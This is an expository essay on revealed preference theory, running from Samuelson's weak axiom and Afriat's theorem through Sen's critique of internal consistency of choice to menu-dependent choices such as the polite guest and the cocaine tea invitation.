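# What consistent choices do and do not show about a chooser's values

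## What does it mean to say that choices reveal a utility?

Revealed preference theory is the part of economics that starts from what people choose and works back to a ranking of their options. If someone's choices are consistent in the right way, a theorist can assign each option a number so that the person always chooses the available option with the highest number. Economists call these numbers a utility function. But the word "utility" is much older than the theory and once meant pleasure, and much of the disagreement over what consistent choices show comes from that earlier meaning.

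### Demand theory without minds

The economists who made utility central to their subject in the 1870s, including William Stanley Jevons, took it to be a feeling. On their view, a basket of goods gave its buyer an amount of pleasure, measurable in principle, and the buyer tried to get as much pleasure as the budget allowed. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, recounts how economists moved away from this view in the early twentieth century. The evidence for it came from introspection, which economists no longer counted as observation. Eugene Slutsky wrote in 1915 that economics had to be completely independent of psychological assumptions to have a solid basis.

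Vilfredo Pareto, and later John Hicks and Roy Allen, kept utility but stopped treating it as a quantity. On their account, a buyer ranks baskets of goods as better, worse or equally good, and this ranking is enough for the theory of demand. Multiplying every utility number by ten, or replacing the numbers with any others that keep the same order, doesn't change the purchases the theory predicts.

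Paul Samuelson argued in 1938 that this repair was incomplete. The new theory still depended on assumptions about the rate at which a buyer would trade one good for another, and he pointed out that if nobody can know by introspection how utility behaves, nobody can know these rates that way either. He found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in even the most modern work. He started instead from the demand function, which gives the basket a consumer buys at each set of prices and each income. He placed a single condition on it, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP.

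If a shopper buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y, then x is "revealed preferred" to y. The axiom requires that she never buy y when she could have afforded x. Suppose she has £10, apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys two apples and four pears. The next week the prices swap, and she buys four apples and two pears. In each week the other week's basket would have cost her only £8, so she chose each basket over the other when she could have afforded either, which breaks the axiom.

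Samuelson used this one condition to derive almost every restriction on demand that Hicks had derived from utility maximisation. *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009), a monograph on the formal theory, quotes the economist Ian Little, who in 1949 judged the new formulation "scientifically more respectable" because it should be possible to explain consistent behaviour by referring only to behaviour.

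WARP compares baskets two at a time, so with three or more goods a shopper can satisfy it even though their choices form a cycle. For example, a shopper might have £5 a week to spend on three goods. Basket A holds two units of the first good and one of the second; basket B holds two of the second and one of the third; basket C holds one of the first and two of the third.

| Week | Prices of the three goods | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Bought |
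|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2, £1, £2 | £5 | £4 | £6 | A |
| 2 | £2, £2, £1 | £6 | £5 | £4 | B |
| 3 | £1, £2, £2 | £4 | £6 | £5 | C |

No two weeks' purchases conflict. She bought A when she could have bought B, but she could not afford A when she bought B, and the same holds for the other pairs. Yet A is revealed preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking fits all three purchases. Hendrik Houthakker ruled out such cycles in 1950 by extending Samuelson's axiom to chains of any length, and he proved that the extended axiom is enough for an ordinal utility function to exist.

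Empirical work mostly uses a later relative of Houthakker's axiom, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Purchases violate GARP if they form a cycle in which the shopper bought each basket when she could have afforded the next, and at least one of the baskets she passed over was cheaper than the one she bought instead. The three weeks above contain such a cycle. GARP suits real data because it applies to a finite list of purchases and allows ties between baskets. Sydney Afriat showed in a 1967 paper that a data set satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous and increasing utility function could have generated it. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys this result and its many extensions. Real shoppers often violate GARP slightly, so economists also measure how large the violations are and how easily a careless shopper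 would have satisfied it.

Whether this fulfilled Samuelson's aim depends on what the aim was. He had set out to remove utility from demand theory and ended with conditions under which a utility function always exists. Bossert and Suzumura remark that, measured against the declared purpose, one might call the outcome a "pathetic collapse", though they add that one should have expected it. Samuelson himself considered it a success. Wong (1978), in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, reports that in 1950 Samuelson declared the programme complete because it had arrived at the full empirical content of ordinal utility theory. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that the usual image of the young Samuelson as a committed behaviourist is misleading, and that he was already an advocate of ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. The aim of doing without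 utility is easy to confuse with the aim of finding out what observable difference utility makes, because the mathematics is the same for both.

### From shopping baskets to menus

A budget is only one way of limiting what a person can have. The general theory, which Kenneth Arrow set out in 1959, begins with any collection of options. A menu is the set of options available in one choice. A choice function is a rule that gives, for every menu, the option or options that the chooser takes from it. If it gives more than one, this usually means that the chooser would accept any of them. Arrow moved beyond budgets because the intuitive case for WARP rests on the idea of someone comparing two things, not on prices.

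Theorists then impose conditions that relate choices from different menus and refer only to choices. The table lists the standard conditions, each with a lunch order that violates it. Transitivity is an exception because it is a property of a ranking, and it applies to choices only through the ranking inferred from them.

| Condition | Requirement | Choices that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Property alpha | Whoever chooses x from a menu also chooses x from every smaller menu that contains it | Soup from {soup, salad, pie}, but salad from {soup, salad} |
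| Property gamma | Whoever chooses x from each of several menus also chooses x from the menu that combines them | Soup from {soup, salad} and from {soup, pie}, but pie from {soup, salad, pie} |
| WARP | Whoever chooses x and rejects y from one menu does not choose y and reject x from another that has both | Soup from {soup, salad, pie}, but salad from {soup, salad, bread} |
| Transitivity | Whoever ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, ranks x at least as high as z | Soup over salad, salad over pie, pie over soup |
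| GARP | Purchases under budgets contain no cycle in which the buyer takes a bundle over one that she took over it, directly or through a chain, at lower cost | The three weeks of shopping above |

Alpha is about menus that shrink, and gamma is about menus that grow. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave both conditions their Greek letters, but he later objected that one cannot call any such pair of choices inconsistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. The formal results hold for the conditions as stated, whether or not violating them counts as inconsistency.

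### The theorem

Suppose there are finitely many options and the choice function covers every menu that can be formed from them. Arrow (1959) and Sen (1971) showed that the choices then satisfy WARP if and only if the chooser always takes whatever ranks highest on the menu according to some complete and transitive ranking of the options. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, it ranks one above the other or ties them. With finitely many options, such a ranking can always be turned into a utility representation, which assigns each option a number so that the chosen option always has the highest number on the menu.

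If the chooser takes exactly one option from each menu, Property alpha is enough by itself to guarantee that a utility represents her choices. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) shows this in a review of the classical results. To construct the utility, we give the highest number to the option she chooses from the full set, remove that option, give the next number down to the one she chooses from the rest, and continue until no options remain. When she chose the highest-numbered option on any given menu, the menu's other options were all still available, so by alpha she also chooses it from that menu.

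Here is the procedure on three options. Someone chooses a from {a, b, c}, a from {a, b}, a from {a, c}, and b from {b, c}. The choice from the full set puts a at the top; with a removed, she chooses b; c comes last. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent these choices. So do 100, 2 and 1, and it would be a mistake to read the second set as a discovery that she likes a enormously and hardly distinguishes the other two. Both sets of numbers predict the same four choices, and no further choice from these menus could favour one over the other. They carry order and nothing else. (Theories of choice under risk can extract more than order, but they do it by adding lotteries to the menus and further conditions on how people choose among lotteries.)

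The theorem still has content. There are 24 ways to pick one option from each of those four menus, and only six of them, one for each ranking of three things, satisfy alpha. Consistency also lets us predict many choices from a few. Arrow observed that in the classical theory the choices from pairs determine the choices from all larger menus. With ten options there are 45 pairs and 968 larger menus, so someone who knew the 45 choices from pairs and assumed the conditions held could work out the other 968.

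If ties let a chooser take several options from one menu, the table's version of WARP is too weak. The theorem then needs a stricter version, under which someone who has chosen x and rejected y never chooses y from any menu that contains x, even alongside x. Alpha and gamma together are also weaker than this stricter WARP. They guarantee that some binary relation generates the choices, meaning that the chooser takes exactly those options to which she prefers nothing else on the menu. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, note that economists commonly treat the existence of such a relation as the minimal condition of rationality. The relation contains no cycles of strict preference, but it need not be a ranking.

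A tea drinker who likes her tea sweet, and can taste two extra spoons of sugar but not one, illustrates the difference. Between one spoon and two she will take either, and likewise between two and three, but between one and three she takes three. Offered all three cups, she will accept two spoons or three. These choices satisfy alpha and gamma but break the stricter WARP, because she rejects one spoon from the full menu while accepting two, and then accepts one spoon when only one and two are on offer. Her choices are not foolish, and a relation of strict preference describes them perfectly well. But she has no utility function of the kind that the theorem supplies, because one and two spoons would need the same number, and so would two and three, yet three must score higher than one.

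The requirement that the choice function cover every menu also matters more than it may seem to, because alpha and WARP can fail to rule out cycles when menus are missing. Bossert and Suzumura retell Howard Raiffa's story of a Mr Jones, who considers property A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. An estate agent can lead him round the circle, charging a small premium for each exchange, until he owns what he started with and has less money. If we saw Jones choose only from the three pairs, his choices would satisfy alpha and WARP, because no pair comes up twice and neither condition links choices from different pairs. If he also chose from a menu of all three, he would violate alpha, because whichever property he picked, he would have rejected it in one of the pairs. Sen showed that WARP rules out such cycles if the menus include all the pairs and triples. When the record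 has gaps, it is safer to test for chains directly, as Houthakker did. Kotaro Suzumura later proved that, for any collection of menus, a ranking exists exactly when no chain of choices leads from x to y while the chooser somewhere takes y and rejects x.

### What the numbers are numbers of

When someone says that a person's choices reveal her utility, "utility" could mean a summary of those choices, a state of mind that causes them, or a measure of how well her life goes. Jevons's generation had little reason to separate these meanings. They took utility to be the pleasure a person felt. The prospect of that pleasure moved her to buy, and utilitarians also thought policy should increase it. Economists kept the word when they adopted ordinal theory and then revealed preference, but they no longer used it to mean pleasure.

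Only the claim about a summary follows from the theorem. Its premises are about which options someone chooses from which menus, and its conclusion is that we can assign numbers to the options that let us recover those choices. A person who always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet satisfies alpha and WARP, and in the example above the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her choices just as well as those of someone who longs for a and dislikes c. But it would be odd to say that she values early letters. She may be bored or following an instruction, or she may have no view about the options.

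Inferring a state of mind from the summary requires a further premise about what produced the choices, and economists disagree about whether they want one. The standard graduate textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, quoted at length in Hands's *The Road to Rationalization*, presents two approaches. One takes the person's preferences as the basic fact about her, while the other starts from her choices and claims the advantage of assuming things only about what can be observed. Samuelson's own language gave support to both. In 1948 he wrote that the consumer, "by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", provided that there is such a pattern. The word "reveals" implies that the pattern was already there. Hands (2014) argues in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* that revealed preference is better understood as a family of sharply different theories, which probably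 explains why critics and defenders so often talk past each other. Some defenders hold that a preference simply is a pattern in choices, in which case no further premise is needed and the alphabetical chooser does prefer a. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it cannot also say that the preference causes the pattern.

The claim about welfare needs a different premise, that people choose what is good for them. Here too the vocabulary makes the premise easy to overlook. In his 1950 restatement, Samuelson wrote that a basket bought when another was affordable is "defined to be 'revealed to be better than'" the other. A reader who forgets that this is a definition will conclude that the consumer is better off, but a smoker who reliably takes cigarettes over chewing gum has not shown that cigarettes are better for him. Economists do use choice data to study welfare. In *Empirical welfare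 economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) start from records of past choices instead of known utilities and ask when an allocation of goods could be efficient, meaning that no other feasible allocation would make someone better off and nobody worse off. They find that an allocation is efficient for some utilities consistent with the records exactly when it is efficient for an incomplete relation, which they construct from the revealed preferences and an assumption of convexity (roughly, that people like mixtures at least as well as extremes). The same allocation may be inefficient under other utilities that fit the records equally well. Whether "better off" in that definition means more than "higher in the order of a person's choices" depends on why the person made those choices, which the records do not show.

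## Can two choices contradict each other?

Sen helped prove the theorem that connects WARP with a ranking of options. Conditions like WARP are usually called conditions of "internal consistency of choice", but two decades later Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea behind that name "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can determine whether a choice function is consistent without an external reference, meaning something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

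He objects to the judgement that a person whose choices violate alpha or WARP has been inconsistent. He doesn't dispute the mathematics, and anyone can check whether a list of choices satisfies either condition.

### From statements to choices

Suppose someone takes x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}, and we know nothing else about her choices. These choices violate both alpha and WARP. Alpha requires her to take y from the smaller menu because she took it from the larger one. Sen argues that she has not yet contradicted herself, even though it may feel as if she has.

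1. Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true, like "it is raining" and "it is not raining".
2. An act of choice is not a statement. Taking x from a menu is neither true nor false.
3. So taking x from {x, y} and taking y from {x, y, z} do not, as acts, contradict each other. Both can happen, and here both did.
4. They would conflict if taking x expressed the statement "x is better than y" and taking y expressed "y is better than x", because "better than" cannot hold in both directions.
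5. Which statement an act expresses, if any, depends on the chooser's aims, beliefs or norms, and a choice function does not record these.
6. So a choice function alone cannot show whether the choices are consistent.

Gekker (2002), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and the Foundations of Rational Choice*, traces the problem to the tacit assumption that acts of choice can agree or conflict on their own, as statements do. Actions that express nothing can still conflict in a practical way, but only in relation to an aim. A man who digs a hole and fills it in again has failed only if he wanted a hole. If he was digging for exercise, he has wasted nothing. Similarly, Raiffa's Mr Jones, who pays to exchange properties until he owns what he started with, has failed only if he wanted to keep his money.

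The argument depends mostly on step 5, and the bare pair is a good test of it. If the chooser wants the better item and thinks that z has no bearing on how good x and y are, her choices do express contradictory statements, and at least one of them was a mistake by her own standards. But if she is following an instruction to take the second-to-last option in alphabetical order, she should take x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}, so both choices were correct. Taking x both times would have satisfied alpha but disobeyed the instruction. She may also have changed her mind between the two choices, in which case each expressed what she thought at the time. If she was tossing coins, her choices expressed nothing about x and y that could be consistent or inconsistent. Her choices are the same in all four cases, so we cannot judge whether they contradict each other without knowing why she made them.

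Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, notes that Sen argues that coherent choices can violate alpha but does not discuss whether incoherent choices can satisfy it. The alphabetical instruction gives an example of each case.

Someone whose choices violate alpha may still be maximizing. Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* quotes Sen's remark that although such a person's ordering varies with the menu, "for each menu there is a clear and cogent ordering". This claim is weak on its own, because for any single choice we can find an ordering that ranks the chosen option first. The orderings explain the person's behaviour only if they all come from one steady aim, such as following the alphabetical instruction.

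Osmani points out that the classical utility theorists had an external reference for judging choices, which was whether they served a preference. Revealed preference theory gave that reference up. Baccelli describes the change as a move from vertical coherence, between each choice and the desires and beliefs behind it, to horizontal coherence, between one choice and another. The formal results about horizontal coherence were so precise that theorists wondered whether they could do without the vertical kind. But if they did, no single choice could be irrational, since it takes at least two to violate a consistency condition. That is hard to accept, because someone who wants to go north and knowingly boards the southbound train has already gone wrong with a single choice.

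### Exceptions and motives

Baccelli separates two claims in Sen's paper more firmly than Sen did. The first is that no consistency condition is compelling without exception. The second is that a condition is compelling only given assumptions about the chooser's preferences. Someone could accept the second claim and reject the first. Perhaps every coherent chooser satisfies alpha, once we know enough about her to say what her options are.

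Sen supports the claim about exceptions with cases that share the form of the bare pair, such as a polite guest who takes an apple when the basket holds two but not when it holds only one. A quicker and more general argument is that any condition with content forbids some pattern of choices, and we can imagine an instruction to make exactly those choices. Someone who follows the instruction does what she set out to do. So if every aim counts, every condition has exceptions. This makes the claim true but rather trivial, and a defender of alpha will probably answer that only sensible aims count. She then has to say which aims are sensible, which requires an assumption about what choosers are trying to do.

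Baccelli doubts that Sen's cases are exceptions to alpha. In one of them, a person accepts an invitation to tea but declines if the host also offers cocaine, because she learns something about the host from the larger menu. Baccelli replies that if she had seen the larger menu first, she would have declined both times. A choice function is a set of choices with no order in time, so he thinks we should write it down only after the chooser has learned everything she can from all the menus. The violation then disappears. He admits that this reply assumes the menus give information about one real situation, whereas we could equally treat each menu as a separate hypothetical situation.

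In the other cases, he argues that alpha holds for the things the chooser cares about, which may be positions on a menu or whole menus rather than the items an observer would list. For example, the person with the alphabetical instruction takes "the last but one" every time. He therefore suggests that a coherent chooser always satisfies alpha with respect to something, though we cannot know in advance what that is.

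Redescribing the options keeps alpha true of coherent choice in general, but it gives little help to someone who has only a record of choices. Baccelli grants that the new descriptions do not fully cancel the violations in the original record. Sen's cases are still exceptions to alpha if it applies to the items as an observer lists them. If it applies instead to whatever the chooser cares about, the observer must find out what that is before testing it.

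Baccelli thinks the same cases strengthen the claim about preferences. He imagines that each of Sen's choosers has a twin with the same choice function and the same initial beliefs, but without the attitude that made sense of the choices. In the bare pair, one twin follows an instruction to take the second-to-last option. The other wants only the better item and considers x better than y whatever else is on the menu. Only the second twin made a mistake, when she took y. Their choices are identical, so no condition on choices can separate them. More observations would not help. If both took y from {w, x, y, z}, an observer would have more reason to suspect the alphabetical instruction, but would be wrong about the second twin.

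Someone who believes that a preference is just a pattern in choices will say that the twins have the same preferences. They can hold that view, but they have to give up the judgement that only one twin made a mistake, which is what the word "inconsistent" was supposed to express.

The twins also suggest, as Sen did not consider, that a chooser's beliefs are not enough to settle what her options are. The twins have the same beliefs but see the options differently. For the twin with the instruction, what matters about x in {x, y} is its place in the alphabetical order, and once z is on the menu that place belongs to y. Baccelli concludes that preferences already help determine what counts as the same option on two menus, before we use them to judge her choices.

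He uses "preference" broadly here and calls his reading of Sen a simplification. Sen's own list of external references includes norms, and a person may obey a norm or an instruction without preferring anything it requires. It is safer to say that the conditions depend on assumptions about what the chooser is trying to do.

### What the list of options assumes

Writing "x" in both menus assumes that taking x when y is the only alternative is the same as taking x when z is also available. In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (a 2009 draft of an article that appeared in 2011), Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu examine what a theorist must decide before stating any consistency condition. The theorist has to list the options, and the list reflects a view of what the chooser cares about. For example, "eat a mango" and "eat an apple" are the right options for someone who cares only about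 which fruit she eats.

One of their examples needs no third option. A customer chooses cold salad over hot soup on warm days and the reverse on cold days. If we describe the options only as "soup" and "salad", she chooses differently from the same menu, so there is no well-defined choice function to which we could apply alpha. If we include the weather in the description, her behaviour is orderly. Gekker reports that the economist Kaushik Basu drew a similar conclusion from the invitation to tea. The guest may later receive the original invitation again, with no cocaine on offer, and decline it because of what she now knows, so her choice from that menu is not well defined.

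Bhattacharyya and her co-authors distinguish two ways in which a list can leave out something that matters. Sometimes the chooser's criterion itself refers to the menu, as the alphabetical instruction does. In other cases the criterion does not refer to the menu, but the menu changes what the chooser knows about the options, as it does for the guest. They show that a theorist who knows the chooser's concerns can often describe the options more fully, so that the violation disappears. They think this does not weaken Sen's argument, because the theorist needs to know those concerns to write the fuller description.

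They also separate the rationality of a person's goals from what they call structural rationality, the coherence of her choices given her goals. Economists mostly decline to judge goals and claim to assess only structure. But choices that are coherent given one set of goals may be incoherent given another, so assessing structure also requires a view about the goals. Starting from preferences instead of choices doesn't avoid this problem. If a person's preferences turn out to be intransitive, we still have to ask whether we described the options as she sees them.

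Bhattacharyya and colleagues think an observer can never be certain that someone has chosen incoherently, because a person could have any of infinitely many concerns and the observer may have missed one. An economist can say at most that the choices are incoherent if her information about the chooser's concerns is correct and complete. But they also don't assume that every violation of consistency points to a hidden concern, since people do sometimes choose incoherently.

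### A prediction instead of a requirement

An economist might accept all of this and still keep alpha as a hypothesis about how people behave, without claiming they ought to behave that way. According to Gekker, Basu also gave Sen this reply. An axiom can explain something only if observation could refute it. Sen's cases show that alpha can fail, and what matters is how often it does. Basu guessed that in political economy the failures would not be marginal.

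Bhattacharyya and colleagues answer that Sen's problem returns in another form. A violation shows that at least one of two hypotheses is false: that the list of options captures what the chooser cares about, or that her choices satisfy alpha when it does. The data cannot show which.

This is right if the hypothesis is that people pursue their aims coherently, but a narrower hypothesis avoids the difficulty. A canteen manager can record orders under the names on the board and check whether alpha holds for "soup", "salad" and "pie". If it does, she can predict that customers who order soup from the full board will still order soup when the pie runs out. She doesn't need to know why they like soup to make or test this prediction. She can use the result to decide how much soup to make, but not to judge whether her customers are coherent.

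In *Is the Idea of Purely Internal Consistency of Choice Bizarre?*, an essay for a volume on the philosopher Bernard Williams, Sen (1996) answers yes to the title question, while admitting that it has "a slight air of mud-slinging". He accepts that there are pragmatic reasons for using conditions of internal consistency, but thinks any attempt to defend or interpret them without an external reference must go wrong. Besides alpha and WARP, the essay targets conditions on choice under uncertainty, such as the sure-thing principle. Roughly, this principle requires that someone who would choose one gamble over another if she knew an event would happen, and also if she knew it would not, should choose the same gamble when she doesn't know. The argument therefore also applies to theories that infer more than an ordering from people's choices.

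### Arrow's theorem without consistent social choice

The formal part of Sen's 1993 paper concerns the choices of a society. Arrow's impossibility theorem, which dates from the early 1950s, is about rules that turn the rankings of a society's members into a single complete and transitive ranking for the society. Given at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule satisfies all of the following conditions:

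- The rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y (the Pareto principle).
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences society always follows.

One response has been to relax collective rationality, the requirement that society's ranking be complete and transitive. Sen's conceptual argument seems to support it. If even one person's choices cannot be inconsistent on their own, it is hard to see why a society's choices should have to satisfy conditions of internal consistency, and one might hope that the impossibility would disappear without those conditions.

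After criticising conditions of internal consistency, Sen extended Arrow's theorem without imposing any of them on social choice, or any notion of "social rationality". Baccelli takes this as evidence that Sen meant the claim about exceptions in its strong form. The remaining requirements relate what society chooses to what its members prefer. For example, the Pareto principle, stated in terms of choices, forbids society to take y from any menu that also offers x if everyone prefers x to y. This restricts how society's choices from different menus fit together, but the restriction comes from what people want, which is an external reference.

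## When does the menu change what it is reasonable to choose?

If someone chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}, z affects her choice between x and y even though she doesn't choose it. Economists call it menu dependence when the ranking of two options changes with the other options available. Whether this is reasonable depends on why z matters to her, and people can have quite different reasons.

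### Manners and fairness

Suppose a guest choosing from a fruit bowl likes mangoes better than apples but thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind. He takes an apple, a1, from the menu S = {m1, a1, a2}, which has only one mango, but a mango, m1, from the larger menu T = {m1, m2, a1, a2}. Sen (1997) uses a case of this form in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*.

1. S is smaller than T and contains m1, which he takes from T. Property alpha therefore requires him to take m1 from S.
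2. He takes a1 from S, so he breaks alpha.
3. From T he takes m1 and rejects a1. S contains both fruits, so WARP forbids him to take a1 and reject m1 there.
4. That is exactly what he does, so he breaks WARP too.

His taste for mangoes is the same throughout. Without m2 in the bowl, m1 is the last mango.

An option's rank on the menu can matter in a similar way. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) retells Sen's story of a guest at a college tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small and a medium slice, she takes the small one. If the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one, which she had turned down before. She may want as much cake as she can have without looking greedy.

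Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, study a rule of this kind. If one slice is larger than all the others, the chooser takes the second largest; if several tie for largest, she will accept any of those. They characterise the rule completely by conditions on choices alone. So the cake eater breaks alpha but isn't erratic. Her choices satisfy a different set of conditions just as strictly, and anyone who knew her rule and the sizes of the slices could predict what she would take.

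Such rules need not come from etiquette. Bhattacharyya and colleagues group the fruit bowl with a case that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957, about an arbitrator who doesn't want one party to bear all the disappointment. In a simplified version, an arbitrator divides 100 points of benefit between two people and wants each to fall equally far short of the most they could have got. If either could have all 100, she gives them 50 each. If a law then caps the first person's share at 50, an even split is still possible, but it would give him the most he could get and leave the second person 50 short. So she gives the first 25 and the second 75, which leaves each 25 short. To keep the division fair, she has rejected the even split from a smaller menu after choosing it from a larger one.

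### Learning from the menu

A guest accepts an invitation to tea, but declines if the host also offers cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain her behaviour by separating the options from their possible outcomes. She ranks four outcomes, from best to worst: having tea in a house she presumes to be free of drugs, staying at home, having tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine herself. If the host offers only tea, she might end up in either kind of house, and she takes the chance. Once he offers cocaine, she knows which kind it is and prefers to stay at home. Her ranking of the outcomes doesn't change. She declines because the offer of cocaine is evidence about the house, not because she follows a rule about menus. Sen calls a menu's value as evidence its "epistemic value".

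The evidence can also be favourable. In another of Luce and Raiffa's cases, a waiter offers steak or fish, and the diner orders fish. The waiter then says that the kitchen also has frogs' legs and fried snails, and the diner switches to steak. In his experience only good restaurants serve those dishes, and he doesn't trust an indifferent restaurant with a steak. Suppose he values a good steak at 10, fish at 6 and a bad steak at 0. If he thinks the restaurant has an even chance of being good, steak is worth 5 to him on average, so he orders fish. If the extra dishes raise that chance to 90 per cent, steak is worth 9, so he orders steak.

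An observer who can watch the menus change over time may be able to tell whether a chooser is learning from the menu or being polite. When the frogs' legs run out, the diner still orders steak because he still believes that the restaurant is good. When somebody takes the second mango, the polite guest goes back to apples. Baccelli's reply to the tea case is that a guest who had seen the larger menu first would have declined both invitations. The same reasoning works for the diner but not for the fruit bowl. A choice function doesn't record the order in which menus appear, so it represents the two cases in the same form.

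### Being free to refuse

Sen argues that being free to refuse something can matter in itself. He contrasts a person who fasts when there is food on the table with one who goes hungry because there is none.

The contrast alone doesn't break any consistency condition, because someone with no food has nothing else to choose. A violation needs a third option. Suppose a prisoner on a protest fast can have a full meal, thin soup or nothing. She eats nothing, because turning down a good meal shows how strongly she feels. When the guards stop offering the meal, she drinks the soup, because turning down thin soup would show much less. She chose fasting from the larger menu but rejected it from the smaller one, which breaks alpha. Her choice changed because removing the meal made fasting a weaker protest, not because she learned something about the soup or was being polite.

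### One preference or many

Sen uses one notation for all of these cases: $R_i^{j,S}$ stands for person i's preferences when person j chooses from the menu S. The notation includes the chooser because it can matter who brings an outcome about. For example, the guest might happily eat the last mango if the host put it on his plate. When the guest chooses for himself, a1 ranks above m1 in $R_i^{i,S}$ and below it in $R_i^{i,T}$.

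His preferences would be menu-independent if a single relation R covered all the options, and his preferences on each menu were just the part of R that concerns the options on that menu. If m1 ranks above a1 in R, it must rank above a1 on every menu that contains both.

A choice function is menu-independent if a preference R of this kind could have generated it, with the chooser taking exactly those options that R ranks at least as high as everything else on the menu. An option x is revealed at least as good as y if the chooser takes x from some menu that contains y. A choice function is binary if we can reconstruct it from these revealed preferences, meaning that on every menu she takes exactly the options revealed at least as good as all the others there. Sen's Theorem 3.2 states that a choice function is menu-independent if and only if it is binary.

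If the function is binary, the revealed relation is a single relation that generates every choice. Conversely, if some relation R generates every choice, the function is binary. Whatever the chooser takes from a menu is, by definition, revealed at least as good as everything else on it. If x is revealed at least as good as y, she once took x when she could have had y, so R must rank x at least as high as y. An option revealed at least as good as everything else on a menu must therefore be at the top of R on that menu, so she takes it.

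Theorem 3.3 adds that a choice function covering every menu is menu-independent if and only if it satisfies alpha and gamma. The polite guest breaks alpha, so no single relation can fit both of his choices. To explain why he takes m1 from T, R would have to rank m1 at least as high as both apples, but then he would have found m1 acceptable in S as well. (The theorems concern choices. Choices that satisfy both conditions don't prove that the underlying preference is menu-independent, as Sen's Theorem 3.1 makes clear.)

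The theorems apply to the options as the observer lists them. So by this test the diner's choices are just as menu-dependent as the guest's, even though the diner always ranks good steak, fish and bad steak in the same order.

### The same problem or a different one?

People sometimes choose differently when someone describes the same options in different words, which psychologists call framing. A patient may agree to an operation if the surgeon says that ninety in a hundred patients survive it, but refuse if the surgeon says that ten in a hundred die. She has probably made a mistake by her own standards, because only the description changed. Sen distinguishes framing from menu dependence, in which the problem itself changes. A polite guest who would take a mango from a bowl of two, but not from a bowl with only one, has made no such mistake, because taking the last mango really is different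 from taking one of two.

This distinction is easy to apply if an observer already knows which problems are the same. Framing appears as two different choices from one menu, while menu dependence appears only when she compares different menus. But she can't learn from the choices which problems are the same. Jullien (2013), in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, imagines a dinner guest called Mike in four situations. He takes an apple when there are two on the plate, but takes nothing when there is only one left. He accepts the last apple when the host hands it to him, but declines it, ashamed, when a drunken guest hands it over while yelling "to hell with good manners". A bare record of the last three situations would list the menu {apple, nothing} three times, with one acceptance and two refusals. It would look like framing or fickleness, although Mike faced a different problem each time.

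She could also make the opposite mistake. A new option may change how attractive the old ones seem without giving the chooser any reason to switch. Researchers have looked for such decoy effects even in animals. Kalai and colleagues mention that restaurant customers tend to order the second-cheapest wine. The customers may think the cheapest is undrinkable, or the second line of a price list may just catch their eye. They would order the same bottle in either case.

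The simplest account of the choices might point to the right reason for them. Kalai and colleagues look for the smallest number of orderings such that, on each menu, at least one of them ranks the chooser's choice first. With N options, N − 1 orderings are always enough, and the proportion of choice functions that need fewer shrinks towards zero as N grows. A small number is therefore some evidence that the choices have a pattern. The diner's choices need only two orderings, one for menus with frogs' legs and one for menus without, and in this case the method gives the right explanation.

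For the cake eater it goes wrong. To explain her choices among N slices takes log₂N orderings, rounded up to a whole number. With four slices, from A (the largest) to D (the smallest), two are enough:

- B, then A, then D, then C
- C, then D, then A, then B

She takes B from {A, B, C}, where it ranks highest in the first ordering, and C from {A, C, D}, where it ranks highest in the second. Her choice from every other menu also ranks highest in one of the two orderings, yet neither ordering has anything to do with looking greedy. Kalai and colleagues accept that a search using only her choices would produce an explanation far from the one that fits the story.

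The observer would learn more by varying the supposed reason and keeping the menu the same. She could convince the diner that the restaurant is good before he sees the menu. If the frogs' legs mattered to him only as evidence of the restaurant's quality, they should then make no difference to his order. She could put the fruit bowl in front of the guest when nobody else is there to want a mango. And she could explain to the patient that both descriptions of the operation give the same odds, then ask whether the patient still wants to treat them differently.

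### Rules people set themselves

So far the guest's manners have been part of his ranking, so that with one mango in the bowl, he counts an apple as the better choice. In Section 6 of the 1997 paper, Sen considers a guest who still wants the mango but does not allow himself to take it. Let K(S) be the set of options his rule permits on menu S. He takes whatever he wants most from K(S), which contains only the apples when the bowl has one mango and the whole menu when it has two.

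Sen proves that on any given menu an "as if" preference can mimic such a constraint. One such preference ranks every permitted option above every forbidden one and keeps the person's real order within each group, so its top option is the permitted one he wants most. On S this ranking correctly predicts the guest's choice, but it misdescribes his taste by putting both apples above m1, as if he liked apples more than mangoes.

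On T the same construction leaves the mangoes above the apples. The two "as if" rankings order m1 and a1 differently, so we can't combine them into a single menu-independent ranking. By contrast, a vegetarian's rule forbids the same dishes on every menu, so one ranking with all the meat at the bottom will reproduce her choices, provided there is always something else to eat.

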